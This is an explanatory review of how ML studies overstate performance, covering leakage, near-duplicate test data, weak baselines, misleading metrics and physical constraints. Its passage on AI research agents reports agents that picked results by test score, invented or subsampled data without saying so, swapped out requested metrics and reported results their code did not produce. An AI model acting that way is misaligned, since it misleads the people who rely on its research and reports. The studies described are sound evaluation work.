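An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp. Researchers who try to detect schizophrenia from EEGs usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds to get more training examples. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) tested the same methods on three public datasets, using two ways of splitting the data. One split assigned segments to the training and test sets at random, and the other kept all of a person's segments in the same set. One method was an ensemble of decision trees, and another used a large model pretrained on many other EEG recordings.

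| Dataset | People | Seconds per person | Trees, split by segment | Trees, split by person | Pretrained model, split by segment | Pretrained model, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU | 84 | 60 | 95% | 82% | 96% | 83% |
| RepOD | 28 | 720 | 97% | 65% | 98% | 73% |
| SU-SZ | 77 | 100 | 94% | 65% | 89% | 59% |

In the RepOD dataset, each person contributes up to 72 ten-second segments, so 28 people become about 2,000 rows. When the data are split by segment, the training set typically contains about 65 other segments from the same person as a given test segment, all with the same diagnosis. A model can then classify the test segment correctly by recognising the person, without learning anything about schizophrenia. Accuracy fell least in the MSU dataset, which has only six such segments per person, but that dataset also has the most people, so the smaller drop may not be due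 to the number of segments.

The same effect occurs with brain scans. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes a test in which accuracy on one dataset was 94% when researchers split it by image slice and 66% when they split it by person.

Sharing patients between the training and test sets can sometimes be acceptable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept dependence between the sets when the claim is about cases with the same dependence. For example, splitting the data by segment could suit a device that monitors people whose earlier recordings helped to train it.

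### How feature selection finds skill in pure noise

Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of course notes, gives an example in which a team wants to predict cancer from 1,000 gene measurements in 200 people. The team picks the 20 genes most strongly related to cancer, then estimates the error of a model with those genes by tenfold cross-validation. In the example, every gene measurement is random and a coin flip decides who has cancer, so no model can be more than 50% accurate on new people. The procedure still gives a high score, for the following reasons:

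1. For each gene, the team compares the average in the roughly 100 people with cancer and the 100 without. If a gene's values have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2/√200, or 0.14.
2. The team keeps the 20 genes with the largest differences. Among 1,000 useless genes, about 20 differ by more than 2.33 standard errors. The average difference among those 20 is 2.67 standard errors, or about 0.38.
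3. Cross-validation now holds back 20 people. These people helped to determine which genes the team picked, so on average they show the same differences as everyone else.
4. A simple model adds up the 20 genes, reversing the sign of any gene that is lower in people with cancer. The group averages of this sum differ by 20 × 0.38, or about 7.5, while the sum has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, within each group. A threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 80% of the held-out people correctly.

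With *q* selected features, *n* cases and an average difference of *z̄* standard errors among the selected features, the apparent accuracy of this model is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\bar z\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The table shows the result for 20 selected features. The true accuracy is 50% in every cell.

| Features to choose from | 50 cases | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
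|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 71% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 86% | 68% |

Chance produces more extreme differences between groups when there are more features to choose from. With fewer cases, these differences are also larger relative to each feature's natural spread. Datasets with thousands of measurements on a few dozen patients have both problems.

Nested cross-validation avoids the leak because each round selects genes without using the held-out people's data. Those people then show no average difference in the selected genes, and the estimated accuracy returns to about 50%.

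Vabalas and colleagues checked the third step with 50 cases of random noise. When they selected ten features using all the cases, the classes differed more in the validation cases as the pool grew from 20 features to 100. *Hands-on training about overfitting* describes a classroom exercise that makes the same point with shuffled labels, where 60% of the cases belonged to one class. A model was 80% accurate when its features were selected using all the data, and 62% accurate when it used every feature.

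The inflation is usually smaller with real features than with noise, because real features often carry some signal and a correct procedure would select many of the same ones. In Racz and Csukly's data, which had about 400 features, keeping the best half made little difference, but keeping only the best ten, with one row per person, inflated accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. Roth found that AUC was inflated by an average of only 0.001 on typical datasets. The average was 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one feature per ten cases, and inflation was as high as 0.10 where there were about as many features as cases.

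### Counting the affected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey combined 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. The online version, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, was last updated in May 2024 and covers 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Roth still cited the figure of 648 in May 2026.

Later counts each cover a single field. Racz and Csukly examined 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from EEGs and found leakage in about 65% of them. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for analyses with leakage and 86% for those without. Leaky results can also enter meta-analyses. *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* (van de Mortel and van Wingen, 2025) re-examined a meta-analysis that had found brain scans better than clinical data at predicting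 whether treatment for depression would work. According to *scicode-lint* (2026), 45% of the brain scan studies in that meta-analysis had procedures consistent with leakage.

The figure of 648 can't be used to work out how common leakage is, because only 20 of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined. Those 20 found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers (55%), but the reviewers did not sample scientific papers at random. One review of legal research contributed 156 of the 560. The share of affected papers ranged from 15% in one neuroimaging review to 100% in reviews of satellite imaging and family relations.

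The count also depends on where people have looked and how closely. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that most of the fields are medical. They suspect this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work. Most reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they would miss many errors. For these reasons, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total "a vast underestimate". However, leakage makes a paper's reported evidence weaker than it looks without proving that its conclusion is false.

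### Civil war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on civil war to see how much leakage had changed its conclusions. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Several newer papers reported that complex models, such as random forests, predicted the outbreak of civil war far better.

Their search found 124 papers. They examined the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression.

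Information about the test cases leaked into training in different ways across the four papers. In one, researchers imputed the training and test data together, filling in missing values with estimates based on the whole dataset. If the estimates also use the outcome column, a filled-in value for a country's economy can reveal whether a war broke out there. Two other papers wrongly reused a dataset that someone had already imputed. The fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

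After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the other, their AUC advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Political scientists had built the logistic regression models to explain past wars rather than to predict new ones. Leakage had raised the scores of these simpler models too, but the complex models had more capacity to fit the misleading patterns.

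One of the other papers had a different weakness, a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war. The new model's AUC was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four baselines.

The reanalysis covers a small set of papers in one field. It was possible only because the researchers had shared their code, since none of the four leaks could have been found by reading the papers alone.

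### Near-duplicates in protein binding data

Most models that predict binding strength from a three-dimensional structure learn from PDBbind, a database of proteins bound to other molecules, called ligands. The usual test is CASF-2016, a set of 285 of these protein–ligand complexes that researchers remove from PDBbind before training. Removing them keeps exact duplicates of the test cases out of the training data, but very similar complexes remain.

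Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, searched for these near-duplicates. They counted a training complex as a close match for a test complex if it met three conditions:

- The proteins had similar shapes, with a score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The ligands were chemically similar and sat in similar positions. The similarity of their fingerprints, plus one minus the distance between their atoms, had to exceed 0.8.
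- The binding strengths differed by no more than 1 pK unit, or a factor of ten.

Graber and colleagues found nearly 600 close matches between training and test complexes, involving 49% of the CASF complexes. A search based on protein sequences can miss some of these. *PLANET v2.0* (2026), for example, looks for overlap only among proteins clustered at 90% sequence identity, but Graber and colleagues show two proteins that have identical binding pockets and share only 53% of their sequence.

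To test how well similarity alone could predict the labels, Graber and colleagues wrote a search algorithm that finds the five training complexes most similar to a test complex and averages their labels. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, and its error was competitive with that of some published deep learning models. An algorithm that compared only the ligands and ignored the proteins did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.707.

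Graber and colleagues then built a filtered training set called CleanSplit. They removed 711 complexes that closely matched a test complex or had almost the same ligand and a similar label. They also removed 1,451 near-duplicates of other training complexes. On CleanSplit, the search algorithm's correlation fell modestly to 0.653, so similarity still predicts a good deal after filtering.

They also retrained two published neural networks, Pafnucy and GenScore. They could not retrain most of the other leading models, often because the code, instructions or data were missing. Trained on the original data, Pafnucy had a root-mean-square error of 1.046 pK units, a typical miss of about elevenfold. Trained on CleanSplit, its error rose to 1.484, or about thirtyfold. GenScore's performance fell much less. The error of the team's own network, GEMS, rose from 1.223 to 1.308.

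| Method, using CleanSplit | Correlation on CASF-2016 | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar complexes | 0.653 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy | 0.746 | 1.484 |
| GenScore | 0.780 | 1.362 |
| GEMS | 0.803 | 1.308 |

GEMS is overparameterised, with about a million parameters, or roughly 63 for each complex in CleanSplit, yet it predicts much better than a similarity search even after filtering. Its score may still be slightly too high. An early version did much worse on the benchmark, and the team then redesigned the network and added features from pretrained language models. They chose the final version by its validation score, but they already knew the earlier version's test score. Test information may also have leaked in through the language models, if their training data overlapped with the test set.

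Graber and colleagues also trained GEMS without protein information. This version had an error of 1.424 with the original data, lower than that of several published models that did use the proteins, and 1.572 with CleanSplit. A model that ignores the protein cannot have learned how the protein and ligand interact, so a good CASF score is weak evidence that a model has learned these interactions.

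### Why models that memorise gain the most

Suppose an interpolating model has an average squared error of 0 on training cases and 1.4 on new ones, while a smaller model has an error of 0.9 on training cases and 1.1 on new ones. If 30% of the test cases are copies of training cases, the smaller model's test error is 0.7 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.04. The interpolating model's test error is 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, so it looks better even though it is worse on new cases.

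Near-duplicates have a similar effect if the model makes similar predictions for similar inputs. The error on the test case is then roughly the difference between the two labels, which was at most 1 pK unit for the close matches in PDBbind.

Roth tested this by copying some of the test rows into the training data. This inflated scores least for naive Bayes, a very rigid method, and at most copying rates it inflated them most for decision trees that could grow without limit. A decision tree's AUC rose by 0.011 more than that of logistic regression when he copied 5% of the rows, and by 0.064 more when he copied 30%. Boosted trees with the usual limits on depth and weights gained less than a single unlimited tree, so the capacity to memorise depends on regularisers as well as size.

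The results for GEMS show where its apparent skill came from. Of the 285 CASF complexes, 144 had no close match in the original training data. Graber and colleagues reported the error on all 285 and on those 144, which is enough to calculate the approximate error on the other 141.

| Training data for GEMS | Error on all 285 | Error on the 144 without a close match | Error on the other 141 |
|---|---|---|---|
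| Original PDBbind | 1.22 | 1.48 | 0.88 |
| CleanSplit | 1.31 | 1.37 | 1.24 |

With the original data, predictions were typically off by about eightfold for complexes with a close match and thirtyfold for the rest, a difference the overall score did not show.

### Does filtering make the test too hard?

Filtering removes data that a model could learn from, but in this case that seems to have done little harm. CleanSplit is about 12% smaller than the original training set, yet after training on it, GEMS made better predictions for the 144 complexes without a close match. Graber and colleagues suggest that clusters of near-duplicates encourage a model to memorise.

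In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a different split, LP-PDBBind, which limits the similarity of both proteins and ligands across the training, validation and test sets. They retrained four scoring methods on it and tested them on several benchmarks, including a new set of complexes deposited since 2020. The retrained versions consistently did better. A team can also use the filtered data only to measure performance, then train its final model on all the data.

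Filtering the training data can make a test harder than real use. Graber and colleagues removed a similar training complex only if its label was close to the test label, because they wanted to keep cases in which a small change in structure has a large effect on binding. Suppose a test complex has a pK of 7 and its four closest relatives have values of 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 9. The filter removes the three relatives that would give a good prediction and keeps the one that would give a bad one. Using the test labels to choose the training data in this way penalises any method that relies on similar cases, which may explain part of the fall in the scores of Pafnucy and the search algorithm. The same rule defines the 144 complexes without a close match, so some of those may also have misleading relatives. A filter that ignored the labels would avoid this problem.

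Drug researchers often work on well-studied proteins, for which relatives of a new molecule are available. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *HonestAffinity* that the best design can depend on whether such relatives exist. They trained several versions of one network on LP-PDBBind and compared the correlations between predicted and measured binding strength. Marking the amino acids that line the binding pocket raised the correlation from 0.567 to 0.646 on CASF complexes that were not in the training set, though many had relatives there. On the strictest LP-PDBBind test, it lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.455 to 0.433.

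Features from a pretrained protein model made almost no difference on those CASF complexes, but lowered the correlation from 0.497 to 0.433 on the strictest test. A team that used only one of the two tests could choose the wrong network for its purpose.

Whether a near-duplicate counts as leakage depends on what the model is claimed to do. A test set containing molecules similar to those in the training set is fair if a chemistry team plans only small variations on molecules it has already tested, but not if it plans a new chemical series.

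## How do baselines, metrics and selective reporting make a model look better?

How good a model looks depends partly on which other method the team compares it with, how the team measures error, and whether the team would have published a bad result. These choices can make a model look better than it is even if the team kept every test case out of training and tested the model only once, on a large sample.

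### What a fair comparison requires

A new model should at least beat a baseline that always predicts the average of the training labels. To justify a complex model, a team also has to compare it with a simple one, such as penalised linear regression, and with whatever method people in the field already use.

The baseline should get the same training data and as much tuning as the new model. If a team tries 100 versions of a network and only one of the baseline, luck is likely to inflate the best network's score but not the baseline's. Scoring the chosen network on fresh cases removes this inflation, but the comparison is still unfair if tuning really improved the network and could have improved the baseline too.

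A comparison of two methods' speed is fair only if they are equally accurate. A standard program for simulating a fluid divides space into cells and time into steps. In two dimensions, doubling the width of the cells cuts their number by a factor of four, and many solvers can then take steps twice as long, so the simulation runs eight times faster but is less accurate. With cells eight times as wide, it runs 512 times faster. A network that is 512 times faster than the fine simulation but only as accurate as this coarse one is therefore no faster than the coarse simulation.

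### Machine learning for fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed how often researchers make this mistake. They looked at partial differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change in space and time, and limited the review to fluid mechanics and related fields. A comparison had to follow two rules to count as fair:

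- It compares the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- It uses a standard solver that is efficient for the equation in question.

McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers, all available by April 2023, that compared the speed of a machine learning solver with that of a standard one. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning was better. Sixty of the 76 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 seemed fair. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper had broken a rule, they counted it as passing. The papers with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller improvements.

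McGreivy and Hakim also repeated the comparisons from ten papers, most of them highly cited, using stronger standard solvers. The table shows five of the results.

| Equation | Published speed of the machine learning solver | Speed against a stronger standard solver |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow, two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Transport by a current, one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
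| Burgers' equation (a simple model of shock waves), one dimension | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a different paper | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

In seven of the ten cases, the stronger standard solver beat the machine learning one. In nine, it was at least 100 times faster than the solver in the original paper. These comparisons also leave out the computation needed to generate training data and train the network. A team saves that much computation only if it uses the network many times.

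The ten reruns mostly cover one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, so they are a poor guide to harder problems. The review excludes weather, solid mechanics and the task of inferring an equation's unknown terms from data. It also stops in early 2023, so it does not show how current methods compare.

### Failures that papers leave out

Publication bias arises when studies with negative results are less likely to be published. Outcome reporting bias arises when published studies leave out or play down their negative results. McGreivy and Hakim found signs of both. Only four of the 82 papers reported that machine learning did worse than the standard solver. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Some papers gave running times for certain equations but not others, and three used a strong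 baseline in the body but a weaker one in the abstract.

McGreivy and Hakim then compared the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods with 60 randomly chosen papers on physics-informed neural networks. These networks are trained to satisfy an equation directly and are known to be much slower than standard methods at solving such problems. Of the 76 papers, 80% mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 8% of the papers on physics-informed networks. Only seven of those 60 papers mentioned either anywhere.

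This contrast is partly due to how McGreivy and Hakim chose the papers. A paper could join the winning group only if it reported a speed comparison somewhere, but the 60 did not have to report one. Seven of the 60 did, and five of those seven (71%) put it in the abstract. The evidence of selective reporting is therefore mainly the 53 papers that gave no comparison. Some teams with fast networks may also have left out the comparison, though they had little reason to. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of reporting bias, not proof.

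Selective reporting could make a method look much more successful than it is, even if every published number is correct. Suppose 100 teams each make a fair comparison, and the new method wins in 20. If 80% of the wins and 8% of the losses are published, readers see 16 wins and about six losses, so the method appears to succeed 71% of the time instead of 20%. With 1,000 teams and the same rates, the apparent success rate would still be 71%, so reading more papers would not correct the distortion. Readers would also miss the losses that show where the method fails, which a team with a new dataset needs to know.

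McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the results before anyone knows what they are.

### Deep models of gene perturbation

Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in a cell and then measure how thousands of other genes respond. They can't test every possible combination of genes, so researchers train models to predict the responses. Some of these are foundation models, which developers pretrain on data from millions of cells and then adapt to a particular task.

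In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep models (GEARS and CPA) with very simple methods. Their first dataset covered 100 genes activated one at a time and 124 pairs activated together. They trained the models on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, tested them on the other 62 pairs, and repeated this with five random splits. Such experiments measure many cells for each perturbation, but the models had only 162 perturbations from which to learn how one differs from another.

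The main baseline assumes that the effects of two genes add up. If *y*₀ is the average expression (activity level) of every gene in untreated cells, and *y*_A and *y*_B are the averages after activating gene A or gene B alone, the prediction for the pair is

$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0$$

This formula has no parameters to fit and uses no data on pairs. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than this baseline on the 1,000 most highly expressed genes.

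The additive formula can't predict interactions, in which a pair of genes has a different effect from the sum of their individual effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. None of the deep models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. This baseline can identify some interactions because the most common kind had a combined effect smaller than the sum, and predicting no change amounts to predicting such an interaction when both genes have strong effects in the same direction.

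The team used three more datasets to test predictions for single genes absent from training. One baseline predicted the average expression across all training perturbations. Another was a linear model that described each gene and each perturbation with ten numbers. No deep model consistently outperformed either baseline. Three of them (scGPT, UCE and scBERT) predicted the same expression for most genes whichever gene had been perturbed.

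Earlier papers had reported better results partly because their comparisons were easier. For example, the linear baseline in the scGPT paper seems to have predicted no change for any gene missing from its training data. In the new comparison, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues may have put the deep models at a disadvantage by mostly using default settings and limiting fine-tuning to three days. To reduce that risk, they asked the models' developers to check the code. Three of the foundation models were not designed for this task, so their results matter less than those of scGPT, scFoundation and GEARS.

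### How predicting no effect can give a correlation of 0.999

Most perturbations change only a small share of genes. Suppose researchers measure 10,000 genes on a logarithmic scale, where one unit means a doubling. Expression has a standard deviation of 2 across genes. A perturbation doubles or halves the expression of 100 genes at random and leaves the other 9,900 alone. The mean squared change across all the genes is then 100/10,000, or 0.01.

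A model that predicts no effect returns each gene's expression in untreated cells. The correlation between its predictions and the true values is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{2^2+0.01}}\approx0.999$$

The correlation is high because some genes are always far more active than others, and the model reproduces those differences. A second hypothetical model predicts all 100 changes correctly on average but has a random error of 0.2 units on every gene.

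| Measure | Model that predicts no effect | Model that finds the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of expression, all genes | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Mean squared error, all genes | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Correlation of changes from untreated cells, all genes | Undefined | 0.45 |
| Root-mean-square error on the 100 changed genes | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The useless model scores better on the first two measures because its error is large on only 1% of the genes, while the second model has a small error on all of them.

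Scoring only the changed genes has the opposite weakness, because it ignores false alarms. If a biologist listed every gene that the second model predicts will change by more than half a unit, the list would include about 99 of the 100 affected genes and about 123 unaffected ones. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* reports correlations for all genes and for a top 20, which helps readers see when a high overall score comes from unchanged genes.

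### Were the metrics at fault?

Researchers often try to avoid this problem by correlating the predicted and actual changes from untreated cells. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, responding to early versions of these benchmarks, showed why even this measure can favour a model that predicts the same response to every perturbation. Cells may react in a common way to any perturbation, or the untreated cells may differ from all the others for some technical reason. Let *V*ₛ be the variance across genes of this shared difference and *V*ᵤ the variance of the effect unique to one perturbation. If the two are uncorrelated, a model that always predicts the shared difference has a correlation of

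$$r=\sqrt{\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_u}}$$

If the shared difference has four times the variance of the unique effect, the correlation is 0.89, even though the model cannot distinguish between perturbations. In 10,000 simulations, Mejia and colleagues found that this kind of model scored higher when untreated cells differed more from the rest or were fewer in number. With fewer untreated cells, their average has more random error, which enters both the predicted and the actual change and makes the two look more alike.

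Mejia and colleagues proposed measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead, so that predicting this average earns no credit. They also proposed a weighted error:

$$\text{weighted error}=\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

The weights *w*ᵢ sum to 1 and are largest for genes that respond differently to this perturbation than to others. Mejia and colleagues estimated the best score a model could achieve by splitting the cells that received the same perturbation into two halves and using one half to predict the other. When they trained GEARS to minimise the weighted error, it became less likely to give nearly the same prediction for every perturbation.

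A later reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, compared 13 metrics on 14 datasets. It checked whether each metric clearly separated two controls, an uninformative prediction and one about as good as a repeat experiment. Mean squared error and the correlation between predicted and measured changes often failed this test. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive one.

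It is much better to choose metrics by how they respond to known good and bad predictions than by which model wins. The replies explain convincingly why the average was so hard to beat, but they don't explain all of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' findings. For pairs of genes, the deep models also did worse than the additive baseline on the genes whose expression changed most, and the interaction test used neither of the two criticised metrics. A weakness of weighted metrics is that they give little weight to false alarms among unaffected genes. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells*, warn that using the test data to pick out the changed genes also lets information about the outcome into the scoring.

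Other work from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both positions. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets, and Stańczak and Niazi credit it with showing that shared differences can inflate common metrics. They also describe a 2026 benchmark of 27 methods on 29 datasets in which the ranking depended on what the researchers held out. TxPert, a newer model that uses a graph of known gene relationships, beat additive baselines on unseen genes, unseen pairs and new cell types. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, an April 2026 review, considers the question of foundation models still open and advises choosing metrics to suit the intended application. *The Delta Gap* (2026) keeps the average training response as the minimum a deep model must beat to show it has learned anything specific to a perturbation.

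### Averages that hide rare cases

An average over test cases can conceal failures in the same way as an average over genes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate molecules bind very strongly, with a pKi of 9, and the rest have values near 6. One model has a typical error of 0.5 on the ordinary molecules but predicts about 6 for the strong binders too, so it underestimates their strength a thousandfold. Another has a typical error of 0.7 on all the molecules. Their root-mean-square errors are

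$$\sqrt{0.98\times0.5^2+0.02\times3^2}\approx0.65\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.70$$

A team that chose by average error would pick the first model, which ranks strong binders no higher than ordinary molecules. The second model would place most of the strong binders near the top of the list.

Reporting the error separately for strong binders would reveal the difference, but only if the test set contains enough of them. A random test set of 50 molecules would contain one strong binder on average, and more than a third of such test sets would contain none.

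### When AI agents build and evaluate the models

AI agents now carry out whole studies and choose which baselines, metrics and results to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls. It used a new task, in which a model has to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not have seen it in their training data.

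| Pitfall | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | The system picks four of 20 datasets, knowing only the best earlier score on each | The systems favoured datasets with high earlier scores or took the first few on the list |
| Leakage | Luo and colleagues flip 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits an honest score to about 80% or 70% | Neither system trained on test data, but both sometimes invented or subsampled data without saying so in the paper |
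| Misusing metrics | The system chooses among several suitable metrics | The systems did not favour flattering metrics, but the order of the list affected their choice, and they sometimes replaced the metric the user had asked for |
| Selecting results afterwards | Luo and colleagues examine which experiments the system reports | Both systems favoured experiments with high test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak |

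The last result is the most serious because it shows that selection on the test set is part of how the systems work. These problems are also hard to see in the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues used a language model to detect them, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code as well.

Studies of newer agents still find many flaws in complete research projects. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it on 100 tasks based on published science. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An AI judge read the code, logs and data from all 800 runs. The paper sorts the failures into 45 types, such as reporting a result that the agent's own code does not produce. The same types recurred in all eight combinations, including those with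 the strongest models. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, the judge agreed with them on 92% of its decisions about individual types of failure.

In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reported on a study of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. The researchers found integrity defects in 114 of the papers, and only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

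Stronger models do make fewer mistakes on narrower tasks. *Tampered ML* (2026) pairs sound machine learning experiments with versions that contain a deliberate flaw, such as leakage, and asks a model to pick the sound one. A pair counts as correct only if the model picks the sound version in both orders, so guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 43% of 1,858 pairs, and Opus 5 and Fable 5 on 78% to 79%.

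*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) tested whether agents avoid a leak when they build models themselves. The data came from successive periods, and each outcome covered 20 days, so neighbouring periods overlapped. An agent that held out random periods therefore tested its model on near-copies of the training data. In 26 of the 28 runs that used such a split, the agent overstated its score by more than 0.2. On most versions of the task, Sonnet made this mistake in 18 of 35 runs, Opus in five and Fable in none, though a Fable run cost 15 times as much as a Sonnet run. When the instructions required a gap between the training and validation periods, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049.

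These studies set different tasks from those of Luo and colleagues, so they cannot show how much the four original pitfalls have changed. They do suggest that an agent that can recognise a flaw may still produce an unsound study, especially when its instructions reward a high score. *LeakBench* (2026), which tests agents that build clinical prediction models, found that an agent that controls both feature selection and evaluation can reintroduce leakage while improving its AUC. In a few small experiments, feedback from an automatic checker led agents to correct such choices.

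## When do physical constraints make up for missing data?

A physical constraint is a known symmetry, conservation law or equation that researchers impose on a model through its design or a training penalty. It acts as a regulariser by ruling out functions that fit the data but break the known rule. Lavie and colleagues describe an inductive bias as a prior, a judgement made before seeing the data. Gradient descent's bias towards small weights is one such prior, but it rarely has a basis in the science. A physical constraint can supply information that a small dataset lacks because it comes from known science.

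### Knowing that a function is even

Suppose a student fits a degree-9 polynomial, which has ten coefficients, to 20 noisy measurements. If the student knows that the function is even, meaning that *f*(−*x*) = *f*(*x*), then the odd powers of *x* must have coefficients of zero, which leaves five coefficients to estimate.

In least squares with *p* coefficients and *n* measurements, the average variance of the predictions at the training inputs is σ²*p*/*n*. If the noise variance σ² is 1, the constraint reduces this from 10/20 = 0.5 to 5/20 = 0.25. Without the constraint, the student would need 40 measurements to get the same variance.

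If the true function is not even, the constrained polynomial cannot fit the function's odd part. When the inputs lie symmetrically around zero, this adds the average square of the odd part to the error, however many measurements the student takes. Suppose the true function is a polynomial of degree 9 and the average square of its odd part is 0.1.

| Measurements | Error without the constraint | Error with the false constraint |
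|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.025 + 0.10 = 0.125 |

A slightly false constraint can therefore improve predictions when data are scarce and make them worse when data are plentiful.

The constraint can also help outside the range of the data, but only in some places. Suppose the function really is even and the student takes all 20 measurements at evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. At *x* = −1, the unconstrained polynomial's prediction has a standard error of more than a million. The even polynomial predicts the same value at −1 as at 1, where the student has a measurement, so its standard error there is below 1. But at *x* = 2 its standard error is in the thousands, because evenness relates 2 only to −2, which is also outside the measured range.

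### Symmetry by design

A model is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, so that *f*(*g*·*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every transformation *g* in some group *G*, such as all rotations. It is equivariant if the output transforms along with the input, so that *f*(*g*·*x*) = *g*·*f*(*x*). When a molecule rotates, for example, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it.

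Averaging a model's predictions over all the transformations makes it invariant:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G} f(g\cdot x)$$

One can make a model equivariant by averaging its predictions over rotated copies of the input, after rotating each prediction back. Many networks avoid this averaging by using only distances and angles, which rotation does not change, or internal features that rotate with the molecule.

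Jensen's inequality implies that, for a convex loss such as squared error, the loss of an average prediction is never larger than the average loss of the separate predictions. Suppose the true function *f*\* is invariant and every transformed version of an input is equally likely among the new cases. The averaged model is then at least as accurate as the original:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-f^*)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big]$$

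The last term measures how badly the original model breaks the symmetry, and averaging removes exactly that much error. This result compares a model only with its own average, so it does not prove that an invariant network will beat a different kind of network trained on the same data, or that the remaining error is small.

The condition on the new cases also matters. If the student averages the unconstrained polynomial with its mirror image, the prediction at 1 becomes the mean of a good prediction at 1 and a very unreliable one at −1, with a standard error above half a million. Imposing evenness before fitting avoids this.

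Built-in rotational symmetry guarantees that a model predicts the same energy for all rotated copies of a molecule, even one unlike any in the training data, but that energy can still be wrong. This gives little help to a chemistry team planning a new series, because rotating a known molecule doesn't turn it into a member of that series.

### How many examples a symmetry replaces

The best evidence on symmetry comes from interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Researchers train these models on the results of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They can either build a symmetry into the network or train it on transformed copies of each example (data augmentation).

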